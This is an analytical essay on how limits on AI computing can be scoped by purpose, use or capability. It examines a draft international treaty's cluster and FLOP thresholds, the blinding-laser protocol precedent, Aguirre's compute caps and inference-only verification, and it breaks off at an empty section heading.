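# Limits on AI computing: scope by facility purpose or by capability

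## Purpose, use and capability in rules on AI computing

Limits on AI computing are rules that restrict who may run very large computations to build AI, or how large those computations may be. Supporters target computing because it is easier to control than the other inputs to an AI system. Anyone who has a copy of the data, algorithms or finished models can make another, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and that a few companies dominate the supply of those chips.

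Anyone who drafts a limit on AI computing has to decide which facilities it covers. It could cover those that their owners designed or use for a restricted activity, such as training a very large model, or every facility whose hardware could support that activity, whatever the owner intends. The choice is difficult because AI hardware is dual-use, meaning that it suits both permitted and prohibited activities. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe apply the term to technology with both civilian and military applications, which they say is nearly all technology. They describe the dilemma this creates for states, which want to curb the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. With AI computing, a single company could use the same machines to answer customers' questions in the morning and start a prohibited training run in the afternoon.

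### What an AI data centre contains

An AI data centre houses logic chips, which do arithmetic, and memory chips, which hold the numbers the logic chips work on. A network joins the chips so that many can share one task. Chips housed together or networked form a cluster. The rest of the building mostly supplies power and removes heat.

According to NVIDIA, the standard version of its H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes per second and draws up to 700 watts. Ten thousand of them would draw up to 7 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 such chips with a facility of about 10 megawatts, which leaves about 3 megawatts for cooling, networking and everything else.

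An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Training is the computation that sets or changes those parameters, both in the long initial run and in later adjustments to a finished model. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, as does much scientific computing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this shared arithmetic makes a large training run difficult to recognise at the level of the chip.

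NVIDIA markets the H100 for training, inference and scientific work such as comparing gene sequences. It also sells a variant, the H100 NVL, specifically for inference on language models. By NVIDIA's figures, the variant does 16-bit arithmetic at 84 per cent of the standard chip's speed and has more memory. The label "inference chip" therefore describes the market NVIDIA is targeting, and a buyer could also use the chip for training.

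The three kinds of work place different demands on a site. A large training run ties thousands of chips into one calculation and needs fast links between them, whereas a small group of chips can serve many models. Scientific work often needs higher numerical precision. Monitors may be able to use these differences, but all three kinds of work run on the same kind of hardware.

Rules on computing often use two units. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts arithmetic steps, and FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the count to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. A limit on training runs normally uses FLOP, since a slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer. A limit on facilities has to use FLOP/s, because a facility has no operations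 to count until someone runs something in it.

An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, or about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, where each number occupies 16 binary digits. The definition has to include the precision because the same chip performs only 67 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits. NVIDIA's page lists 1,979 trillion for 16-bit work, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip certain zeros in the data, which doubles the rate. If a rule sets a limit in FLOP/s without specifying these details, the limit is open to dispute by a factor of two or more.

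### Four things a rule can attach to

If a company builds a site with 10,000 H100s to run a chatbot, a rule could cover or exclude the site on any of four grounds.

Design purpose is what the engineers built the site to do. Floor plans, purchase orders and the network layout are evidence of it, and suppliers hold copies, so an owner would struggle to falsify the whole set later. However, this evidence goes out of date, because a new tenant may use the site differently while the drawings stay the same.

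Declared intention is what the owner tells the authorities the site is for. Inspectors can compare the declaration with customer contracts, or ask whether a chatbot the owner says it runs there has enough users to need so many chips. But an owner can change its plans quickly without leaving physical evidence, and a cloud company that rents out chips may not know what its customers intend. A purpose-based rule covers a facility because of what someone designed or built it to do, or because of what its owner intends, so it has both weaknesses.

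Actual use is what the chips are doing or have done. A use-based rule covers an activity, such as a training run, wherever it takes place. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six sources of evidence on use: records kept by the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They expect that a determined state could defeat the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. The human sources need less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

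A rule that restricts only how computing is used, such as a ban on large training runs, does not by itself reveal that a site exists or give inspectors the right to enter it. Inspectors need both that knowledge and that right to install a network tap.

Capability is what the hardware could do, regardless of the owner's intentions. A capability-based rule covers any facility able to support the prohibited activity. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. The evidence for applying such a rule is mostly physical. Inspectors can count chips, read model numbers and trace cables. Satellites can provide evidence before inspectors arrive, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that they reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, chiefly by their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller facilities.

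### Capability as configured and after modification

"Could support" has two readings. Suppose the chatbot company has wired its 10,000 chips in small groups, with links between the groups too slow for joint training. As configured, the site cannot carry out a large training run. An inspector can establish this from the cables, switches and link settings, and it is good evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats such limits as ruling out a larger run even if the operator's account of its workloads is incomplete.

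However, the company might buy faster switches. How much the site could do after modification depends on how hard the limit is to undo. An inspector would want to know whether the limit is in software or hardware, how much spare power the site has, whether there are switches in a nearby warehouse, and how long a supplier would take to deliver more. This evidence is much less conclusive, and there is no clear cutoff for what counts as a possible modification, because almost any large shed with a grid connection could become an AI data centre with enough money and time.

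A drafter therefore has to limit how far a capability test reaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would put a cluster above a set size under monitoring if its owner could configure the chips to train or run AI. Hardware originally made for another function can also count if someone could effectively repurpose it. An empty shed would not be covered, because the test applies to chips.

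Breakout time gives a way of judging how much a possible modification matters. It is the time from a decision to break a rule to completion of the prohibited act. Suppose that the act is a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training. Ten thousand H100s at their full rated speed would finish in 28 hours:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 seconds

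Real clusters fall well short of the rated speed. At half of it, the run takes a little over two days. If the company must first spend three months on rewiring, its breakout time is three months and two days, and nearly all the warning that inspectors get comes from the rewiring. Now move the limit to 10^26 FLOP. The run alone takes almost eight months on the same chips, and the rewiring adds comparatively little. Whether a rule needs to reach capability after modification therefore depends partly on where its threshold sits. (These figures leave out preparing data and recovering from failed attempts, so they are on the short side.)

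### What coverage brings

A rule's scope determines which facilities it covers, but not what happens to them. The rule may ban those facilities, require them to be licensed or declared to an authority, or subject them to inspection. A scope that would be absurd for a ban can be tolerable for a declaration requirement.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its capabilities, and an even rougher guide to its dangers. They therefore recommend using a training computation threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, such as reporting or tests of the model, and warn against treating it as an end in itself.

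Under a two-part rule based on the same separation, capability determines who must declare their clusters and accept monitoring, and use determines what is prohibited. The draft by Scher and colleagues has this form. It requires clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities, whatever their owners use them for. It prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. A hospital that compares genomes on a large cluster would have to declare the cluster and admit monitors, but could continue that work.

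This arrangement fills the gap in a rule based only on use by giving inspectors a list of sites and the right to enter them. An undeclared cluster is itself a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove that anyone has trained a model on it or explain why the owner hid it.

Monitoring AI computing intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever holds the data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan risks leaks, but they accept that risk because they think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. People who consider that danger smaller will find the same monitoring harder to justify.

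### "Specifically designed" against "capable of"

A short phrase can change a rule from one based on purpose to one based on capability. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. It took effect in July 1998, and United Nations treaty records list 109 parties. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and some of those lasers can injure an eye, so the drafters needed wording that would not ban them.

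*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts the negotiations from the perspective of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for a ban. An early draft used the phrase "primarily designed". The United States proposed "specifically designed" and explained that this would include lasers for which blinding was only one of several functions. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and Britain preferred "primarily". The Red Cross delegate objected that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous adverb and pressed the others to write out the American reading. As a result, the text explicitly covers lasers for which blinding is either the sole function or one of several.

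Two weapons that were close to sale at the time show the effect of the wording. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised its Portable Laser Disturber partly as a way to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The American Laser Countermeasure System was mounted on a rifle. Its stated purpose was to detect and jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. The table compares both weapons with ordinary military lasers and adds an imagined protocol on lasers "capable of" causing permanent blindness.

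| Device | "Specifically designed" (actual text) | "Capable of" (imagined text) |
|---|---|---|
| Portable Laser Disturber | Covered | Covered |
| Laser Countermeasure System | Doubtful | Covered |
| Range-finders and target markers that can injure the eye | Not covered | Covered |

A ban on blinding lasers defined by capability would be far easier to apply than one defined by purpose, because a laboratory could measure the beam and nobody would need sales leaflets as evidence. But it probably would have had no chance of adoption. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reported that in January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, opposed any protocol because of the difficulties it would create for legitimate lasers. Britain complained that even a draft ban on turning beams against eyesight would force it to restrict normal use. Delegates expected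 to need consensus, so either government could have stopped the text.

The fate of the American weapon partly supports purpose-based rules. The Pentagon cancelled it in October 1995, while the conference was still in session, even though the finished Protocol exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck concluded that governments were following the Protocol's general intent and had not taken advantage of its wording. A loosely worded purpose rule can therefore hold when the states concerned want it to, but this is less reassuring for AI agreements between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

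The negotiators also disagreed about how to prove intent. Germany proposed a version banning orders to use lasers for the purpose of blinding, and some delegates objected that intent is hard to establish. The chairman and the Red Cross replied that criminal courts establish it all the time. Courts usually do so after the harm, with witnesses and a defendant, whereas an inspector at a data centre has to judge intent before the training run finishes. The Protocol offers no model for doing this, since its negotiators dropped a proposed ban on production partly because it would have required intrusive verification.

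Scher and colleagues quote the Protocol as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early, but they depart from its language, which they consider too weak because it does not prevent anyone from building such a technology by accident. Their draft also removes the need to prove purpose by requiring the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence.

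### Two errors in drawing the line

A scope rule can cover harmless facilities or miss dangerous ones. A laser rule based on stated purpose misses a laser that can blind from a kilometre away if its stated purpose is to jam gunsights. The "capable of" wording covers the range-finder, even though it is harmless.

The harm from covering a supercomputer by mistake depends on what the rule requires. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls, largely to protect privacy and ordinary research. Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" among the clusters that their treaty would cover. A physics laboratory with several thousand H100s would be exempt under a rule based on purpose, but a rule based on capability would treat it as a large AI cluster. Covering the laboratory by mistake would cause some expense and irritation if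 the rule required a declaration and regular visits, whereas a ban would stop its research.

Capability-based rules also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips and leave open whether ordinary processors or consumer graphics chips could also be used to break the rules. They expect that dangerous capabilities may require less computation over time, so a threshold that was adequate at signing could later let dangerous sites through. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models may be dangerous even with very little computation. Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases, but it also covers many more harmless sites, and small facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

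A purpose-based rule is most likely to miss a site whose stated purpose was true when it opened. The chatbot company told the truth about how it would use its 10,000 chips, so nobody monitors them. Two years later, new owners decide to train a prohibited model. If the chips already have fast links between them and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the run takes a little over two days. Inspectors who hear about it from a whistleblower the following week arrive after the model has been trained.

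## A draft treaty that covers every large chip cluster

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have put the chatbot company's site under monitoring on the day it opened, because the site has 10,000 H100s and the treaty monitors any cluster larger than 16.

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft treaty in November 2025 and later revised it. They wrote it to illustrate what governments could sign if they came to fear superintelligence as much as the drafters do, and they describe many of its numbers as best guesses. The articles are still specific enough to analyze, and some of their rules depend on purpose, some on use and some on capability.

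### A promise about purpose, backed by quantities

In Article I, the treaty's central promise, each country undertakes not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence by any means. The word "seek" makes this a rule about purpose, so an inspector relying on this rule alone would have to show what a developer was trying to build.

The draft treaty adds firmer tests. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so the same article also bars activities that materially advance toward it, and later articles define many of those activities by numbers of operations and chips. Article I also sets a capability test, under which only countries that join may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

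Article II(2)(a) links these limits to the promise by presuming that a developer who exceeds them without authorisation was aiming at superintelligence. Suppose a company trains a weather-forecasting model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP without asking for permission. The company may have no interest in superintelligence, but other governments can treat the run as a serious violation without establishing its motives. This is harsh on the company, but it could have applied for an exemption first, and the alternative is to argue about motives when a possibly dangerous model already exists.

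### Limits on training runs

Article IV is the use-based part of the draft. Alongside the ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, it limits post-training (further training of a finished model) to 10^23 FLOP.

Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the country sends a report to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's international inspectorate, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

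The revised text gives these limits names, such as the Monitored Threshold and the Strict Threshold, and Article IV uses these names where the first version had figures. The figures have not changed.

The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be impossible to contain. A developer can, however, estimate a training run's FLOP total before it begins, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips.

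The strict limit is low by commercial standards. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP.

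The drafters think that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but they set the limits this low because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It openly calls the strict limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough, given the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The 10^22 threshold is a riskier bet because nobody checks the methods in runs below it, so 10^22 FLOP would have to remain insufficient even with illegal improvements in algorithms.

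The post-training limit deals with existing models. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. An agreement can't realistically stop people from using those models. The drafters think it can stop people from changing them substantially, because large changes need a lot of computing.

### Exceptions based on purpose

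The fourth paragraph of Article IV allows exceptions based on purpose. The technical body may authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council that oversees the technical body, could each veto an exception.

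A purpose test is safer here than in the definition of a covered facility. The developer asks in advance, inspectors can look at the code and data, and the developer has to wait if the inspectors aren't convinced. A carmaker that says it is training a driving system will struggle to pass off a general chatbot as one when inspectors can read its training data. The exception also covers only the training run. The carmaker still has to declare its cluster, so inspectors would know about the site even if the run were approved by mistake.

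Some of the sharpest disagreement about the plan also concerns its list of exceptions. In an online discussion of the draft, one critic argued that AI safety researchers need to experiment on the most capable models they can control, and that a halt would slow them down along with everyone else. A defender replied that a research team could petition the international body for more computing, and that independent experts could check whether the experiment needed it. The defender would require large safety experiments to be justified one at a time, whereas the critic wanted a plan built around them. An exceptions clause can accommodate either view, but the number of exceptions would differ enormously.

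### AI chips and covered clusters

Article II defines an AI chip partly by whether its maker designed it mainly for AI work, but it defines a covered chip cluster by capacity. A covered cluster is a set of chips with a combined computing capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 15,800 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The chips can be in one place or connected by a network. For networks, the draft sets a threshold of 25 gigabits per second between separate chassis, the boxes that hold the chips, because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower.

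Scher and colleagues measure chips' combined computing power because, they say, there is no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips. An inspector would struggle to classify the H100 by design, for example, since NVIDIA's product page markets it for both AI and scientific work. Adding up the chips' speeds would require only a parts list.

Design still matters further up the supply chain. Article VI requires monitoring of factories that make AI chips, and stops production at any factory where monitoring isn't feasible. At that stage there is no cluster to measure, so the rule depends on which products count as AI chips. The drafters leave the exact definition to an annex, so negotiators still have to settle this difficult boundary, though only for manufacturing and sales.

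The first version of the draft treaty used arithmetic speed alone to determine whether a cluster was covered. The drafters acknowledged that fast memory also matters for training but judged it less important than speed. The revised version keeps the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents and adds a limit on memory, because the models a cluster can handle depend on both its speed and its memory.

### Declaration and monitoring under Article V

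A company that owns a covered cluster may keep it, but Article V requires each country to locate its covered clusters within 120 days and bring them into facilities that it declares to the technical body. Each country must also submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them, and update it at least every 90 days.

After that, a country can't move chips without the inspectors' knowledge. It must give 14 days' notice of a transfer and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. The sites must also be physically accessible, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

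The chips in a large data centre can stay where they are, in private hands, while inspectors check that the owner uses them for work unrelated to AI or for permitted AI work, such as running older models. Article VII sets out how they would check. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this especially onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. It might be a greater burden for a university that bought its own cluster to keep patient records on the premises.

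Groups of chips totaling less than 16 H100-equivalents can stay in undeclared places if nobody combines them into a larger cluster or uses them for prohibited training. Countries must make reasonable efforts to watch sales for signs of new clusters. The drafters decided against requiring registration of every sale of powerful chips because they expect few chips to be left over once countries have found the clusters.

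The drafters reject the lighter approach of monitoring only new chips. Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, the drafters argue that danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total. They also reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and even if every owner cooperated, the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips.

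People who share the drafters' fears have a more serious objection, which is that a country that keeps its chips keeps the means to break the agreement. Its government could expel the inspectors and start training on the machines it already had, so breakout time might be short. If countries had instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The draft depends heavily on that optimism. Declared clusters are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable, but other governments would still have to act in the time available.

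The drafters also describe an alternative to the 120-day deadline, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This schedule would match how quickly intelligence agencies can find sites of each size, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller ones.

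### How the drafters arrived at 16 chips

The limit on cluster size follows from the limits on training. The time that a run takes is

time = FLOP threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. The drafters assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 runs at about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. They also assume 50 per cent utilisation and call the combination realistic but optimistic. For 16 chips, the calculation is

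16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The prohibited level is 100 times higher, so the same chips take 100 times as long to reach it, about two years. The next table applies the formula to clusters of 8, 16 and 64 chips. The drafters say a lower limit of 8 might become necessary, and a critic proposed a higher limit of 64.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (permission needed above this) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (training limit) |
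|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |

The owner of an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold in about a week. The drafters accept this because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. They want the higher threshold to be impractical to reach, and MIRI points out that a run of 730 days would be unprecedentedly long and might be discovered before it finished. The post-training limit, in the middle column, would take 73 days to reach. That is an ordinary length for a project, so the cluster limit does much less to prevent breaches of the post-training limit than of the training limit.

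Cost was another consideration. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, which few individuals would spend. Nobody would reach the threshold by accident by collecting old games consoles.

The draft's weakness is that small clusters are hard to detect. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. The draft requires owners to declare clusters of 16 or more chips, but inspectors could reliably catch violations only at much larger sizes. For clusters in between, the draft relies on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and the slowness of small clusters. But a 64-chip cluster that nobody declared or found could still reach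 the training limit in six months.

Any fixed limit will also go out of date. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and says newer data appear to show a faster decline. At a factor of three, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than a single H100 after three to give the same protection. The drafters recognize that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

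Their solution is to restrict research on more efficient AI methods, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Anyone who supports the cluster limit but rejects the research restrictions needs another way to keep the limit from shrinking. The draft lets the Director-General lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

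### The objection that 16 is too few

The critic who proposed a limit of 64 chips started from the largest training runs at the time, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 16-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years to match one. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the critic saw no reason to monitor a cluster that could not match one of them within many lifetimes. The critic chose 64 chips because training such a model on them would take about 50 years, even if better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of ten.

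The drafters' side replied that the two calculations use different targets. The critic measured the time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the draft prohibits training above 10^24, which is 500 times lower. They also recommended using 8-bit speeds, which cuts the 1,980 years to about 1,000. This correction matters much less than the choice of target, which explains almost all of the disagreement. That choice depends on how far below the largest existing models a cautious limit should be.

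The critic has a point about proportion. If 5 × 10^26 FLOP has proved tolerable, a ban at 10^24 rules out many models that are probably harmless, and the cluster limit is low because the ban is low. But the tenfold allowance for better algorithms is small for a 50-year plan, since a threefold improvement each year would use it up in a little over two years. The critic's number is safe only if the research restrictions work very well, which is a lot to assume when arguing to relax another part of the same agreement.

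Another reader doubted the limit for the opposite reason, thinking that 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence. A single H100 could supply that much in about 28 hours. No rule about clusters could prevent this, so the reader concluded that a plan should avoid depending on such enforcement. The drafters' only defence against this case is their restrictions on research. If the reader is right, lowering the limit from 16 chips to eight would not help.

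### Aguirre's caps on models and speed

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits on computation for a similar reason but sets them far higher. Aguirre wants governments to prevent both superintelligence and AI that matches people while being highly autonomous and general. He relies on computing limits mainly to prevent superintelligence, because he thinks a cap would have to be quite low to prevent the other kind of AI.

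| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report training above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Training prohibited above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Cluster size that triggers monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s |
| Cap on the speed of a running model | None | 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |

When he wrote in March 2025, no one had yet used 10^27 FLOP to train a model. His cap would eventually have stopped further growth, whereas the draft treaty would have banned new models of a size that companies were already training.

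Aguirre's caps also apply to a different quantity: all the computation that could have influenced a model's output, including data preparation and the training of any earlier model that supplied material for the new one. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model, then uses its answers to train a second model with another 5 × 10^26. Each run is below the cap, but the second model's total is 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds it. This rule is use-based and counts computation at every site that contributed to the model. If the two models were trained at different sites, an inspector at the second would need trustworthy records from the first.

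His speed limit applies to running models, which the draft treaty permits if the models existed before it. He worries about very fast AI systems even if their training was within the training limit. The speed limit applies to each system separately, so a data centre with far more than 100,000 H100s could still be legal if it served many separate models that each ran below the limit.

Another proposal also uses a capability test. Any cluster with fast internal links that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s would need hardware that reports its activity and regularly gets permission from a remote controller, called a governor, to keep running. This threshold is just over 60 times the draft treaty's, so it would exempt most university clusters and leave far fewer sites to find.

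The two plans disagree most about whether chips can be reliably monitored and controlled remotely. Aguirre believes that current chips already have the features needed for a first version of remote control, and compares it to the way Apple can lock a stolen phone. Monitors would receive measurements of activity without seeing the data or the models. Scher and colleagues consider these methods immature. An owner could refuse to install the necessary update, and nobody could do much about it without knowing where the chips were. Scher and colleagues think it would probably take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to withstand a capable government, and more time to build or convert them. This is largely why they would require countries to gather chips into known buildings, and they say that gathering might become unnecessary if the technology improved.

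The drafters' caution seems warranted for an agreement between rivals. Unlike a phone thief, a state trying to defeat a chip lock would have its own engineers and years of uninterrupted access to the hardware. Remote control is more convincing for companies inside a country whose government wants the rule to work, and Aguirre would start there.

His caps depend less on a system's purpose than the draft treaty's limit does. He would exempt developers of narrow systems, which are built and trained for a fixed set of tasks, from the strictest legal liability for harm, but not from the computing cap. The cap would apply to a medical model as much as to a chatbot until governments agreed to raise it. The draft treaty sets a far lower limit and makes exceptions for useful purposes. Exceptions are less necessary with a limit of 10^27 FLOP because few specialised systems come anywhere near it.

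Aguirre acknowledges that as chips get faster, smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually a single chip, will reach 10^18 FLOP/s. His limit would then apply to people it was never meant to cover. The draft treaty's limit has the same problem, because an H100-equivalent is also a fixed rate of computation. Aguirre also accepts that better algorithms could force governments to lower the caps or make computation a poor guide to danger, and that his scheme would provoke privacy objections.

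### What the United States and China would have to accept

Both plans come from private experts, and both depend on agreement between the United States and China. Aguirre's plan begins with the United States acting alone. Its government would ask companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any new training above 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it would require registration of training runs above 10^25 FLOP and monitoring features in AI hardware. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips, overseen by a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

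Scher and colleagues give the two countries equal power from the beginning. The two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body. Each would also keep its own intelligence effort, so neither would have to rely on the international inspectors alone. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

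Because the draft treaty defines clusters by capability, it requires a larger concession than a ban on training would. As written, Article V covers every qualifying cluster within a country's jurisdiction, with no exemption for government-owned ones. A supercomputer at a weapons laboratory would be covered even if nobody there had ever trained an AI model. The draft restricts access to sensitive data, including classified material, but a rival government would still learn the machine's location and number of chips. A purpose-based rule would keep the laboratory out of the register, but the rival government would have no way to check that it qualified for the exclusion.

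The drafters judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and reaching the full agreement in stages.

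## Data centres allowed to run AI models but not to train them

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the chatbot company could keep its 10,000 H100s and continue serving its existing model, as long as it didn't train a large new one. The same chips can be used for both training and inference, so inspectors would have to either tell which one the chips are running or limit the machines so that they can serve customers but can't do a large training run.

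Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, distinguishes two tasks that a treaty might give inspectors. Inference-only verification confirms that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within an agreed limit, such as a number of FLOP. Lui thinks training verification is arguably harder technically, but it would let some training continue. Specialists are increasingly interested in developing inference-only verification first, and Lui warns them against committing entirely to it. The draft treaty would need both, because most sites would only run existing models while a few did approved training.

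An owner could also build a site for inference from the start. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes such a facility, with one-way data links and fixed software, and says engineers could build it today with proven technology. However, the design is meant to stop foreign states from stealing or tampering with models, so a foreign inspector would still need evidence that the owner had followed it.

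### Why training moves more data between chips

Developers usually train a large model on many groups of chips at once, and each group holds its own copy of the model. One step of training goes like this:

1. Each group runs a different batch of examples through its copy. This is the forward pass.
2. It compares the results with the right answers and works backwards through the model, calculating how each parameter should change. This is the backward pass, and it produces a gradient, a list with one number for every parameter.
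3. The groups send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Every group changes its parameters by the same average amount, so the copies stay identical. This is the optimiser update.

The heavy traffic between groups comes from exchanging gradients. If a model has 5 billion parameters and each value in the gradient takes two bytes, the gradient is 10 gigabytes, and the groups have to exchange it at every step.

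Inference needs only the forward pass. A group receives a customer's question, runs it through the model and sends back a reply, which might be a few kilobytes of text. Groups that serve different customers have no results to combine. (The chips within a group do exchange a lot of data during inference if the model is too large for one chip, so a limit has to apply between groups.)

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes per second, and considers replacing them with links at ordinary internet speeds or slower. The table shows how long a 10-gigabyte gradient would take to cross each kind of link.

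| Speed of the link | One exchange | 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes per second | 0.025 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 100 megabytes per second | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

Training a strong model takes at least several thousand exchanges, so the last column is an underestimate. Even so, ordinary internet speed would only delay a run of this size, while the slowest link would make it infeasible by the usual method.

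### How a network limit restricts capability

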